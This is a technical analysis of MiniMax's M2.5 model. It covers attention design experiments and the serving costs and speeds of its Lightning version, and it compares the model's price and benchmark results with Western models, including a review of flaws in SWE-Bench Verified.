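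The second reason was the software and hardware for running the model. According to MiniMax, linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision numbers, and it was unclear how to combine it with speculative decoding, a way of generating tokens faster. Caching was also harder. Full attention keeps separate data for each token, so a later request can reuse everything up to the first changed token. A running summary mixes the tokens together, so a provider would have to save a copy at every point from which a later request might continue. Raschka notes that this matters especially for coding agents, but also that these limits come from existing software and don't apply to every cheaper method. MiniMax thought the problems looked solvable.

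The company also tried sliding-window attention, in which some layers cover only the most recent part of the text. The computation those layers need for each new token stops growing once the text is longer than the window. MiniMax converted some layers of full-attention models and continued training the models on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It tried different proportions of the two kinds of layer, and mixed both kinds of attention within a layer.

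On short texts the conversion did little harm. The two versions scored 85.5 and 85.6 on MMLU, and exactly the same on MATH. They also both scored 99 on two tests with texts of 32,000 tokens from RULER, a set of artificial tasks for long inputs. The gap opened up at greater length:

| Test before instruction training | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
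| RULER, several hidden facts in 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| HELMET, learning a task from examples in the input | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| MTOB, translation from Kalamang into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, translation from English into Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with very few speakers, and the model has to learn it from a grammar book in its input. This task and the common-words task both require information from all over a long text, so a layer with a limited window should do badly on them.

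MiniMax then trained both versions to follow instructions and tested them as agents. The version with sliding windows did worse on five of seven tests. It solved 50.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 54.7% for full attention, and scored 21.0 on a simulated telecom help desk, compared with 32.5. It did better on a similar simulation of a shop, with 67.5 against 62.3, and on one search test. Some of these differences mean little, such as the 1.9-point gap on GAIA, which amounts to two of the 103 questions MiniMax used.

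The long-text results are too large and consistent to be chance, and they justify MiniMax's decision not to convert M2 in this way. They are weaker evidence about models that have sliding windows from the start. MiniMax suspects that the parts of the model that search a whole text for information form early in training, and that later training can hardly change them. If so, the timing of the conversion may have caused much of the loss in performance. The company pointed readers to models from other developers, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, for further study of long-text performance.

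MiniMax later developed a form of attention that takes less compute. This supports Scholak (2025), who in *Trouble in LA LA Land* had objected to readers taking the blog post as proof that such methods had failed for good, since MiniMax had not said that. The new method, presented in June 2026 in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the keys and values of all tokens but uses only a few of them at a time. A small added component scores the earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens. For each group of queries that share a key, the layer picks the 16 most relevant blocks, always including the current one, and applies ordinary attention to those 2,048 tokens. Unlike a sliding window, which keeps only recent tokens, this method can use any part of the earlier text.

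Lai and colleagues compared three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention from almost the beginning, and the third switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. The three scored similarly on most tests. After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. So late conversion can work if the layers still have access to the whole text. In the earlier experiment, sliding windows had lowered scores by 18 points on the subtests with common and frequent words. The converted model lost 1.4 points on these subtests, although the two experiments used different models and slightly different tasks. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains in retrieving information from long texts.

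At a length of a million tokens, the method cut the arithmetic in attention by a factor of 28.4. Speed rose by less, 14.2 times for reading input and 7.6 times for generating text, because choosing the blocks also takes time.

MiniMax adopted the method in its next large model, M3. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that M3 uses it in 57 of its 60 layers. MiniMax reports that all 68 layers of M4, from December 2026, use a newer version that also shrinks the KV cache. Both models have considerably more active parameters than M2.5.

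M2.5 came out four months too early to use this. It would have gained less, since its maximum length is about 200,000 tokens. Even so, with M2.5's dimensions and a scoring component as wide as the one Lai and colleagues seem to have used, their formula gives a nearly tenfold reduction in attention arithmetic for an input of that length. Reading the input would take about 7 quadrillion operations in total instead of 33 quadrillion. The KV cache would still take up 50 GB, because any block might be needed later.

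## How does Lightning reach 100 tokens per second, and what does speed cost?

MiniMax has not published how it serves M2.5-Lightning, and wrote in the launch announcement only that it serves M2.5 "natively" at 100 tokens per second. It also described the two versions as identical in capability, so it probably runs the same model in two ways. The simplest way to make Lightning faster is to serve fewer customers at once on each group of chips. M2.5 can also draft several tokens ahead, which may contribute. Serving fewer customers at once makes each token more expensive. In tests on several kinds of chip, going from about 50 to about 100 tokens per second roughly tripled the cost per token, but Lightning's output price is only twice that of M2.5.

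### Why a smaller batch is faster

During decoding, the chips spend most of their time fetching data from memory. At the speed of a single H200, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, the arithmetic with the active parameters takes about a hundredth of a millisecond per token, while fetching those parameters takes more than two milliseconds.

Operators therefore decode for a batch of customers at once, producing one new token for each customer at every step. The length of a step sets the speed each customer gets. A 20-millisecond step gives each customer 50 tokens per second, and halving the step to 10 milliseconds raises that to 100.

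Each added customer makes the step longer, because the chips must read that customer's KV cache and usually some more experts. But the step grows more slowly than the batch, so the chips produce more tokens per second in total. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares a large batch to a bus, which is slow but cheap per passenger, and a small batch to a racing car, which carries one or two people quickly at a high price.

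A rough calculation shows the size of the effect for M2.5. Eight H200s can read 38.4 terabytes per second from memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, so four can read 19.2. If each customer has 10,000 tokens of context and the router picks experts at random, the best that four chips could possibly do is:

| Customers in the batch | Weights read per step | KV caches read per step | Length of a step | Speed per user | Output for all users |
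|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 GB | 2.5 GB | 0.7 ms | 1,400 tokens/s | 1,400 tokens/s |
| 25 | 127 GB | 64 GB | 9.9 ms | 100 tokens/s | 2,500 tokens/s |
| 70 | 204 GB | 178 GB | 19.9 ms | 50 tokens/s | 3,500 tokens/s |

With 25 customers instead of 70, each customer gets tokens twice as fast, but the chips produce 29% fewer tokens in total. The chips cost the same per hour, so each token costs 40% more. Real chips are much slower than this, because the calculation counts only the time spent reading from memory.

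For very long texts, however, extra speed adds little to the cost of each token, though tokens are expensive to produce at any speed. SemiAnalysis has built a benchmark from real coding-agent sessions, in which the median input is 140,000 tokens. (At best, a median of 99.2% of the input could come from the cache, so a 90% share is quite plausible for agents.) M2.5's KV cache for 140,000 tokens takes up about 36 GB, and four H200s have room for at most nine such customers. In the same idealised calculation, nine customers would get 50 tokens per second each and four would get about 110. The total is about 450 tokens per second in both cases, because the chips spend most of each step reading caches that the customers can't share.

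### How experts complicate batching

The chips also read fewer weights for a smaller batch, because the customers' tokens go to different experts. With random routing, 25 customers would use 55% of the 256 experts in each layer, 70 would use 89%, and 128 would use 98%. Cutting the batch by 64%, from 70 customers to 25, therefore reduces the weights that the chips have to read by only 38%.

Real routers spread tokens across slightly fewer experts than random choice would. Patel and colleagues measured this on DeepSeek R1, which also picks eight of 256 experts for each token. A batch of 32 used 50–60% of the experts in a layer, compared with 64% under random choice.

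The experts also affect how an operator should divide the model among its chips. It can slice every expert and give each chip one slice, which keeps the chips equally busy but requires them to combine their results after every layer. Or it can put whole experts on different chips and send the tokens to them. In a small batch, this leaves some chips with little to do while the busier ones delay the whole batch. On a single server, Patel and colleagues found that slicing was better for batches of up to 16, and that the changeover came at about 32. So a fast service and a cheap one may need different setups even if they use the same weights. Since all requests in a batch move at the same pace, MiniMax probably runs Lightning on its own groups of chips.

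New input can also slow a batch down, because the chips normally pause decoding for everyone else while they read one customer's long input. Reading 100,000 new tokens takes four H200s more than a second, during which a Lightning customer should have received over 100 tokens. Operators can split the input into smaller pieces, which spreads out the delay, or use separate chips for prefill and decoding. Using separate chips removes the interruptions, but the operator then has to send each KV cache from one set of chips to the other.

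### Drafting several tokens at once

Chips can also produce more than one token per customer in a step. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts a few tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. This takes much less time than generating them one by one, because the full model can process the drafted tokens in parallel, as it does with input.

M2.5 has three small multi-token prediction modules that draft upcoming tokens. SemiAnalysis lists one layer for each, compared with 62 in the main model. Suppose the text so far is "The server ran out" and the modules draft "of memory yesterday". The full model processes these three words in one pass and computes its own choice for each position. If its choices match "of memory" but the next one is "and", the software keeps the first two words, adds "and" and discards "yesterday". Each pass produces between one and four tokens.

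The model usually picks at random among the likely tokens, so the check has to work with probabilities. If the drafting module gave a token probability q and the full model gives it p, the standard method keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. If the software rejects the token, it picks a replacement at random from the tokens to which the full model gives a higher probability than the module did, in proportion to the difference. A token then comes from an accepted draft with probability min(p, q) and from a replacement with probability p − min(p, q). These add up to p, the same probability as if the full model had written the token alone. MiniMax likewise reports in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* that drafting leaves the output quality identical.

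The gain depends on how often the full model accepts a drafted token. If it accepts each one with probability a, one pass produces 1 + a + a² + a³ tokens on average. That is about 1.9 tokens at 50% and almost 3 at 80%. An acceptance rate of about 55% would double the speed if a pass took no longer than before. MiniMax has not published its acceptance rate.

MiniMax first trained the main model with a single module. When it later expanded to three, it initialized them with weights copied from the main model, because randomly initialized modules learned slowly and temporarily made the main model worse. MiniMax briefly trained only the modules, then trained them together with the main model. Leaving the main model unchanged throughout produced worse modules.

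Training the model to predict further ahead may even have improved it slightly. In a small test model, adding one module raised the MATH score from 19.6 to 21.3 and the KorBench score from 14.1 to 15.0. MiniMax describes the improvement as consistent, but the other three tests changed by less than half a point, and MMLU fell by 0.1.

Drafting is less effective in a model with experts, because the drafted tokens may need different experts. For a single customer, checking four positions would use about 30 experts per layer instead of eight, and the chips would read 31 GB of weights instead of 11. With 25 customers, most of the experts are in use anyway. A pass with drafts would take about 48% longer by the calculation above, but at an acceptance rate of 80% each customer would still get tokens twice as fast. The gain shrinks again in very large batches, as Patel and colleagues explain, because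 the chips have little spare capacity for the extra arithmetic.

Drafting can greatly reduce the cost of generating tokens at high speeds. Patel and colleagues report that it cut the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11 in a test of DeepSeek R1 on NVIDIA's GB300 chips at 150 tokens per second per user. Without drafting, the chips could presumably reach that speed only with tiny batches.

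A smaller batch is a more likely explanation than drafting for Lightning's higher speed. Drafting would make the slower version cheaper to run too, so MiniMax has good reason to use it for both. Other companies that host M2.5 may have to train their own drafting model because, judging by their parameter count, the published weights don't include MiniMax's three modules.

M2, which has the same design, already ran at about 100 tokens per second and cost $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*. Artificial Analysis measured 101.9 tokens per second for M2 on MiniMax's own API. M2.5 kept the same prices but ran at half the speed, and customers who wanted 100 tokens per second had to pay twice as much for output.

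### What speed costs on known hardware

SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, measures how many tokens various chips produce at different speeds per user. It groups M2.5 and M2.7 together because they have the same architecture. SemiAnalysis calculates the cost per token by dividing a chip's hourly cost by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. The hourly costs, from July 2026, are estimates for a very large cloud company that owns its chips. Anyone who rents them would normally pay more.

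The H200 results for short inputs come from SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 — H200 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar*, and those for longer inputs from SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 — H200 vs MI325X Performance per Dollar*. SemiAnalysis has also measured the B200, from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation:

| Chip and hourly cost | Tokens in and out | Speed per user | Throughput per chip | Cost per million tokens |
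|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, $1.22 | 1,000 in, 1,000 out | 48 tokens/s | 1,270 tokens/s | $0.27 |
| H200, $1.22 | 1,000 in, 1,000 out | 72 tokens/s | 640 tokens/s | $0.53 |
| H200, $1.22 | 1,000 in, 1,000 out | 96 tokens/s | 390 tokens/s | $0.86 |
| H200, $1.22 | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 34 tokens/s | 3,360 tokens/s | $0.10 |
| H200, $1.22 | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 56 tokens/s | 2,340 tokens/s | $0.14 |
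| H200, $1.22 | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 78 tokens/s | 1,680 tokens/s | $0.20 |
| B200, $1.73 | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 37 tokens/s | 10,432 tokens/s | $0.046 |
| B200, $1.73 | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 62 tokens/s | 5,345 tokens/s | $0.090 |
| B200, $1.73 | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 86 tokens/s | 3,213 tokens/s | $0.150 |

The throughput figures for the H200 follow from its hourly cost and the cost per token.

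These costs are per million tokens of input and output combined. For the H200 with longer inputs, SemiAnalysis's text refers to output tokens and its chart to total tokens, but the chart is right. SemiAnalysis gives about 19 simultaneous requests at 56 tokens per second each, which together produce some 1,060 output tokens per second. At $0.14 per million output tokens, the whole setup would cost about $0.55 an hour, which is less than half the cost of one H200, and M2.5 doesn't fit on one. With total tokens, the figures match a setup of four H200s almost exactly.

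The $0.27 figure therefore can't be compared directly with MiniMax's output price of $1.20. In the test with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, charging the whole cost to the output would double the listed figures, to $0.53 at 48 tokens per second and $1.72 at 96. With 8,000 tokens in, it would multiply the listed figure by nine, to about $1.30 at 56 tokens per second. Long inputs look cheap in the table only because most of the tokens are input.

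Doubling the speed raises the cost much more than the idealised calculation suggests. For short inputs on the H200, the cost rises 3.2-fold between 48 and 96 tokens per second, as the number of simultaneous users falls from about 54 to nine. Other chips give similar results for the longer inputs. On the older H100, the cost rises 2.7-fold, from $0.19 at 50 tokens per second to $0.51 at 100, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M2.7 on H100*. SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M2.7 on MI355X* shows that throughput per chip on AMD's MI355X falls from 7,692 tokens per second at the lower speed to 2,575 at the higher one, which triples the cost. On NVIDIA's GB200, another Blackwell chip, the cost rises from $0.060 at 50 tokens per second to $0.19 at 91, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*.

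Reading memory explains only part of the time each step takes. With nine users and short texts, four H200s should need about 3.3 milliseconds to read the weights and caches for one step, but at 96 tokens per second a step took 10.4 milliseconds. Much of the rest is probably overhead. The chips run each step as a long series of small programs, with a short delay before each one starts. When they share the work within each layer, they also exchange results up to twice per layer, or up to 124 times per step in M2.5. These delays hardly shrink when there are fewer users, so they take up a larger share of each step as the speed goes up.

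The cost climbs even faster at still higher speeds. On the B200 with 4-bit weights and no drafting, going from 110 to 154 tokens per second cut the throughput per chip from 2,744 to 772, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Speculative Decoding*. So a 40% increase in speed multiplied the cost by 3.6.

Extra speed costs less at the lower end of the range. With longer inputs on the H200, going from 34 to 78 tokens per second only doubles the cost. The longer inputs probably help, because reading them takes the same work at any output speed. Better hardware also lowers the cost. A B200 at 62 tokens per second produces tokens slightly more cheaply than an H200 at 34. For the even newer B300, SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M2.7 on B300* gives costs of $0.051 at 50 tokens per second and $0.065 at 75, only 27% more. However, the two B300 results use different software, and SemiAnalysis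 warns that its costs for setups with separate prefill and decoding chips are not directly comparable with the others.

InferenceX is a better guide to how costs change with speed than to what MiniMax spends. It uses random text and turns off caching, so an operator serving many agents could spend much less on processing input. MiniMax may also use different chips and its own software.

### Did Lightning's price rise as much as its cost?

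At launch, the price difference between Lightning and M2.5 was smaller than these measurements would justify. If MiniMax's chips performed like the ones SemiAnalysis tested, producing tokens at the higher speed would have cost the company nearly three times as much. Lightning's output price was double that of M2.5, and its input price was the same. Customers therefore paid 80% more for Lightning if they used equal amounts of input and output, and a third more if they used eight times as much input as output. For the agent that fixes a software problem, the extra was between 14% and 44%, depending on how much of the input came from the cache.

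Charging the same input price as M2.5 made sense because faster output doesn't make prefill more expensive. The later increase to $0.60 has no such technical reason, but it raised the price of most requests to twice that of M2.5, which is closer to the probable difference in serving cost.

Lightning may have had a lower margin than M2.5. MiniMax may also be able to double the speed for less than InferenceX suggests, by using drafting or newer chips, or the slower version may not have run in batches as large as 50 tokens per second would allow. We can't tell from the prices alone which of these is true. We also can't tell from a larger markup on one version whether the prices cover the company's total costs.

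### What speeds did customers get?

MiniMax kept its promise for the slower version. DeepInfra's *MiniMax-M2.5 API Benchmarks* (2026) gives a median of 49 tokens per second for M2.5 on MiniMax's API in April, with requests of 10,000 input tokens. DeepInfra sells access to M2.5 itself and recommends its own service, but it lists itself as slower than several competitors. For M2.7, which should run at the same speed on the same chips, there are measurements in Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M2.7 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* from July:

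| Company hosting the model | M2.5, April 2026 | M2.7, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SambaNova | 395 tokens/s | 400 tokens/s |
| Fireworks | 193 tokens/s | 212 tokens/s |
| Clarifai | 143 tokens/s | not listed |
| Together AI | 95 tokens/s | 93 tokens/s |
| SiliconFlow | 85 tokens/s | not listed |
| DeepInfra | 66 tokens/s | not listed |
| MiniMax | 49 tokens/s | 54 tokens/s |
| Novita | not listed | 52 tokens/s |

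Fireworks served M2.7 four times as fast as MiniMax's standard version and charged the same price, $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output. Together AI also charged those prices and nearly reached Lightning's speed. So at least for M2.7, customers could get 100 tokens per second or more from another company without paying extra. Some of these hosts save time by storing the weights in fewer bits. Together AI served M2.5 with 4-bit weights, which halves the amount of weight data to read compared with MiniMax's 8-bit weights but can slightly change the answers.

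The evidence that Lightning reaches 100 tokens per second is mixed. In *MiniMax-M2.7-highspoeed is no longer m...*, a user called Cereal reported that a benchmark they wrote had consistently shown about 100 tokens per second for M2.5-highspeed, Lightning's later name, but only 75 to 80 for the fast version of M2.7. Vercel later measured 44 tokens per second for M2.5-highspeed on MiniMax's API and 54 on Novita's. OpenRouter also recorded 44 for the version priced at $0.60 and $2.40, while another host reached 130 at half the price.

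Both figures of 44 date from after the input price rose, when M2.5 was no longer MiniMax's main model. MiniMax may have moved Lightning to fewer chips by then. Resellers' figures can also come out low if they include the wait before the first token, especially for short answers. Lightning quite possibly delivered 100 tokens per second in its first months, but customers who paid double for it later in 2026 seem to have got no more speed than with the ordinary version.

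Speed matters even to people who just want to read an answer, because M2.5 and M2.7 write out their reasoning first. Artificial Analysis calculated that M2.7 on MiniMax's API takes 62 seconds to produce a 500-token answer, including about 50 seconds of reasoning. The same answer took nine seconds on SambaNova's service, and would take about half a minute at a steady 100 tokens per second.

SambaNova uses chips it designed for decoding, and it charged 3.5 times as much as the other hosts for Artificial Analysis's mix of tokens. Its newer SN50 chip is faster. SambaNova's *SemiAnalysis Benchmarks SambaRack SN50 with Fast Inference on MiniMax M2.7* (2026) reports about 800 tokens per second with all 16 chips in a rack working on the same requests, and about 400 with the rack split into two groups of eight, which can serve more users. In an earlier demonstration of the same chips, SambaNova ran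 the prefill on ordinary H200s.

Ordinary chips can get part of the way there with better software. SemiAnalysis tested a program called TileRT on GLM-5, a larger Chinese model. TileRT runs the whole decoding step as one continuous program instead of many small ones, which avoids most of the delays between them. Eight B200s reached 340 tokens per second with it, compared with 181 for the fastest earlier result on any NVIDIA system, but TileRT could serve only one request at a time. Lightning's 100 tokens per second is modest by comparison, and ordinary chips and software can reach it.

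### Was Lightning twice as fast as other frontier models?

MiniMax's announcement words this claim as both "nearly twice" and "two times faster". The claim holds for Claude Opus 4.6, which LMSpeed, a website that compares models, lists at 44.9 tokens per second. Lightning's advertised speed is only 37% higher than the 72.8 tokens per second that the site lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the claim doesn't hold for that model. The slower M2.5, whose price MiniMax advertised most, is about as fast as Opus 4.6 and slower than GPT-5.2.

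Generating tokens faster also doesn't necessarily finish the work sooner. In MiniMax's own tests, M2.5 and Opus 4.6 took almost the same time to fix a software problem. If M2.5 was writing twice as fast, something must have offset the gain, such as writing more tokens or waiting longer for its tools. MiniMax did not state which version it used, so the test may have run at the lower speed.

Anthropic also began selling a faster Opus on 7 February 2026, five days before M2.5 came out. It said the new fast mode for Opus 4.6 was up to 2.5 times as fast. Based on LMSpeed's figure, that would be up to about 110 tokens per second, slightly more than Lightning. Anthropic says fast mode is the same model in a different configuration, with identical quality, so Opus's two modes resemble MiniMax's two versions of M2.5.

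The extra charge was much higher, though. Fast mode cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal prices of $5 and $25. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, noted a 50% discount until 16 February, so customers were paying three times the normal price on the day M2.5 came out. For inputs of more than 200,000 tokens, prices rose to $60 and $225, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Switching to fast mode mid-conversation also meant paying the full input price for everything so far, or $3 for 100,000 tokens.

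Patel and colleagues argue that Anthropic needed only smaller batches for fast mode, not special hardware. They estimate that DeepSeek R1 on B200s costs about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second and around $4 at 125. That is about seven times the cost for 2.5 times the speed, which is close to Anthropic's ratio, though they note that R1 and Opus 4.6 are different models. They add that fast mode can still save money when an agent is using expensive equipment. If a slow agent ties up a $3.3 million rack of chips for 2.5 times as long, the rack's owner needs 2.5 times as many racks to do the same work.

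Anthropic has since cut the extra charge. Its product page *Claude Opus 4.8* also lists the newer Opus 5.5, at $4 for input and $20 for output at normal speed, and $8 and $40 in fast mode. Fast mode still provides a speed-up of up to 2.5 times, but now costs twice the normal price, the same ratio as between MiniMax's two versions of M2.5 in October 2026.

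## Is M2.5 really ten to twenty times cheaper than Western models?

The claim is roughly right for output tokens. At the list prices of February 2026, output from the models MiniMax named cost 8 to 21 times as much as output from the slower M2.5. The advantage was smaller for finished work. In an independent coding test, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about nine times as much per problem as M2.5, and GPT-5.2 about five times as much, but both solved more problems. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Western model with about the same results as M2.5, cost only twice as much as M2.5.

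### List prices in February 2026

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.6*, lists the model at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Google's *Start building with Gemini 3* lists Gemini 3 Pro at $2 and $12. MiniMax's third comparison, "GPT-5", is ambiguous because OpenAI had released several versions under that name. The original cost $1.25 and $10, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). The newer GPT-5.2, which was already out when M2.5 was released, cost $1.75 and $14, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2*.

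All three companies take 90% off for cached input, as MiniMax does. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the cached price for the original model, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6* the discount for Opus, and AI Cost Lab's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* the price for Gemini. The last three columns show how many times as much each model cost as MiniMax's:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Output, against M2.5 | Output, against Lightning | Input, against both |
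|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | 21 times | 10 times | 17 times |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $0.175 | $14.00 | 12 times | 6 times | 6 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 | 10 times | 5 times | 7 times |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $0.125 | $10.00 | 8 times | 4 times | 4 times |

The ten-to-twenty range fits the slower version well if "GPT-5" means GPT-5.2, but it fits Lightning only in the comparison with Opus. MiniMax also chose to compare output prices, where its advantage over all four models was larger than on input. The caching discounts are the same, so the input ratios also apply to cached input.

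Input makes up much of an agent's bill, so the overall ratio falls between the two. If each model used as many tokens as M2.5 did on one software problem in MiniMax's test, with 90% of the input cached, M2.5 would cost $0.36, GPT-5 $2.17, Gemini 3 Pro $2.93, GPT-5.2 $3.04 and Opus 4.6 $6.63. The Western models would therefore cost 6 to 19 times as much.

The ratios would be higher for requests above 200,000 input tokens, but M2.5 can't accept requests much longer than that. Above that threshold, Anthropic raised the prices of Opus 4.6 to $10 and $37.50, and Google charged $4 and $18 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to VentureBeat.

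### What a finished task costs

Models rarely use the same number of tokens for the same task. MiniMax said that a problem from SWE-Bench Verified cost 10% as much with M2.5 as with Opus 4.6, but did not publish either amount. If both models had used the same number of tokens, M2.5 would have cost between 5% and 8% as much as Opus, depending on the version of M2.5 and the share of cached input. So if the 10% is correct, Opus probably used between half and four-fifths as many tokens as M2.5. A podcast host quoted by VentureBeat put the cost per task at about $0.15 for M2.5 and $3.00 for Opus, which is twice the advantage that MiniMax claimed.

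The most useful independent figures come from SWE-rebench (2026), a benchmark that collects new problems from open-source projects every month, so that models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. For February 2026 it had 57 problems from 46 projects. Each model worked in the same simple agent program and tried every problem five times:

| Model | Solved, on average | Solved at least once in five attempts | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem | Cost per solved problem |
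|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 70.2% | 1.30 million | $1.12 | $1.72 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 64.4% | 73.7% | 1.01 million | $0.62 | $0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% | 75.4% | 1.42 million | $0.66 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.8% | 64.3% | 0.73 million | $0.42 | $0.74 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 54.6% | 63.2% | 2.33 million | $0.13 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 68.4% | 1.95 million | $0.26 | $0.50 |

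The last column divides the cost per problem by the share of problems solved. Per problem, Opus cost 8.6 times as much as M2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro (the successor to Gemini 3 Pro) cost 5.1 times as much, and GPT-5.2 cost 4.8 times as much. Per solved problem, the ratios fall to about seven for Opus and four for GPT-5.2. M2.5 was still far cheaper than the leading Western models, but its advantage was about half what you would expect from the output prices.

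Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens. M2.5 used 1.8 times as many as Opus and 2.3 times as many as GPT-5.2. Its input price is one-seventeenth that of Opus, but needing 1.8 times as many tokens would reduce that advantage to about a factor of nine.

This effect, often called verbosity, also distorts price comparisons among Western models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost slightly more than Opus 4.6 on a test of office work, although Sonnet is cheaper per token. Sonnet used 280 million tokens and Opus 160 million. On an earlier set of tests, Opus 4.5 used about half as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus therefore cost only 25% more to test, even though its output price was more than twice as high.

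On the ten tests of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, however, M2.5 wrote about as much as Opus 4.6, with 56 million output tokens to Opus's 58 million or so. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that testing Opus cost $2,486. Output accounts for about $1,450 of that, while M2.5's output cost about $67. If M2.5 also read as much input as Opus, its whole run would have cost about $130, a nineteenth as much. So MiniMax's ratio can hold for tasks with long answers and few steps. M2.5's price advantage seems to shrink mainly when it works as a coding agent, which is the use MiniMax had in mind.

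### How caching and settings change the ratio

Cost comparisons are only meaningful if all the models can use caching. SWE-rebench first tested Anthropic's models without it, because customers have to turn it on. After the testers turned it on, Claude Sonnet 4's average cost per problem fell from $5.29 to $0.91.

In October 2025, SWE-rebench overstated the cost of using MiniMax M2 because it tested the model through OpenRouter, which did not support caching for M2 at the time. M2 cost $0.44 per problem, not much less than the $0.51 for OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, whose output price was almost ten times as high. The testers later ran M2 again on MiniMax's own platform, with caching.

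DeepSeek V3.2, a more recent case, had an output price about a third of M2.5's but cost $0.75 per problem in the February test, nearly six times as much as M2.5. Only 16% of its tokens came from the cache, compared with 90% for M2.5. SWE-rebench's likely explanation is that the server ran short of memory and kept deleting cached data.

MiniMax left caching out when it calculated token costs for its own test of office work. It did not say whether the 10% figure also leaves out caching.

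The program that runs the agent can matter even more. When SWE-rebench ran Opus 4.6 in Claude Code instead of its own simple program, the cost per problem rose from $1.12 to $4.91, and the number of tokens from 1.3 to 3.1 million. Claude Code also solved fewer problems (58.4%), perhaps partly because it sometimes stops to ask a question, which nobody answers in an automated test.

MiniMax used Claude Code for its main results on SWE-Bench Verified. The token count suggests that M2.5 cost $0.36 to $0.52 per problem there, if 90% of the input was cached. The $4.91 for Opus is 9 to 14 times as much. The problems are different, so this is only a rough check, but it makes MiniMax's figure of 10% look plausible for Claude Code. With a leaner program, both models cost less and the gap in dollars shrinks from more than $4 to $1.

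Customers can also set how much many models reason. Opus 4.6 has four effort levels, and at the highest it used about twice as many output tokens on the Intelligence Index as Opus 4.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026). The two models have the same prices, but the run cost $2,486 with Opus 4.6, compared with $1,510 for Opus 4.5 as reported by The Decoder. Anthropic recommends the medium level for tasks on which the model thinks too long. A comparison with Opus at maximum effort therefore makes M2.5 look relatively cheaper, while one at low effort would make its quality look relatively better.

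### Can retries make up for lower quality?

A customer could spend some of the savings on rerunning M2.5 whenever it fails, but in SWE-rebench's test this would not have been enough to catch up with Opus. M2.5 solved 63.2% of the problems at least once in five attempts, slightly below the 65.3% that Opus averaged with one attempt. M2.5 tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems.

Retries also use up much of the price advantage. Someone who retried until a correct solution appeared would need about 2.7 attempts per problem on average. If recognising a correct solution cost nothing, that would come to roughly $0.35, about a third of the cost of one attempt with Opus. In practice, recognising a correct solution is often the expensive part.

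All of this is uncertain because the test had only 57 problems. The gap of 10.7 percentage points between Opus and M2.5 is about six problems, and it could differ in another month. M2.7 scored 51.9% on the same test, lower than M2.5, which may be due to chance.

### Could SWE-Bench Verified tell these models apart?

MiniMax's case for equal quality rested largely on its score of 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified. In February 2026, the benchmark's developers ran it with the same small agent program and the same instructions for every model. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%. M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored 75.8%, followed by Opus 4.6 with 75.6% and GPT-5.2 with 72.8%.

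M2.5 scored 4.4 points lower than in MiniMax's own test, but it effectively tied with Opus 4.6, with a difference of one problem out of 500. MiniMax's comparison on this benchmark was therefore fair, even if its own setup produced higher scores.

Four days after Willison's post, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-Bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description,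 so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

Those 82 problems are 16% of the set, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The leading models already scored between 73% and 81%, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

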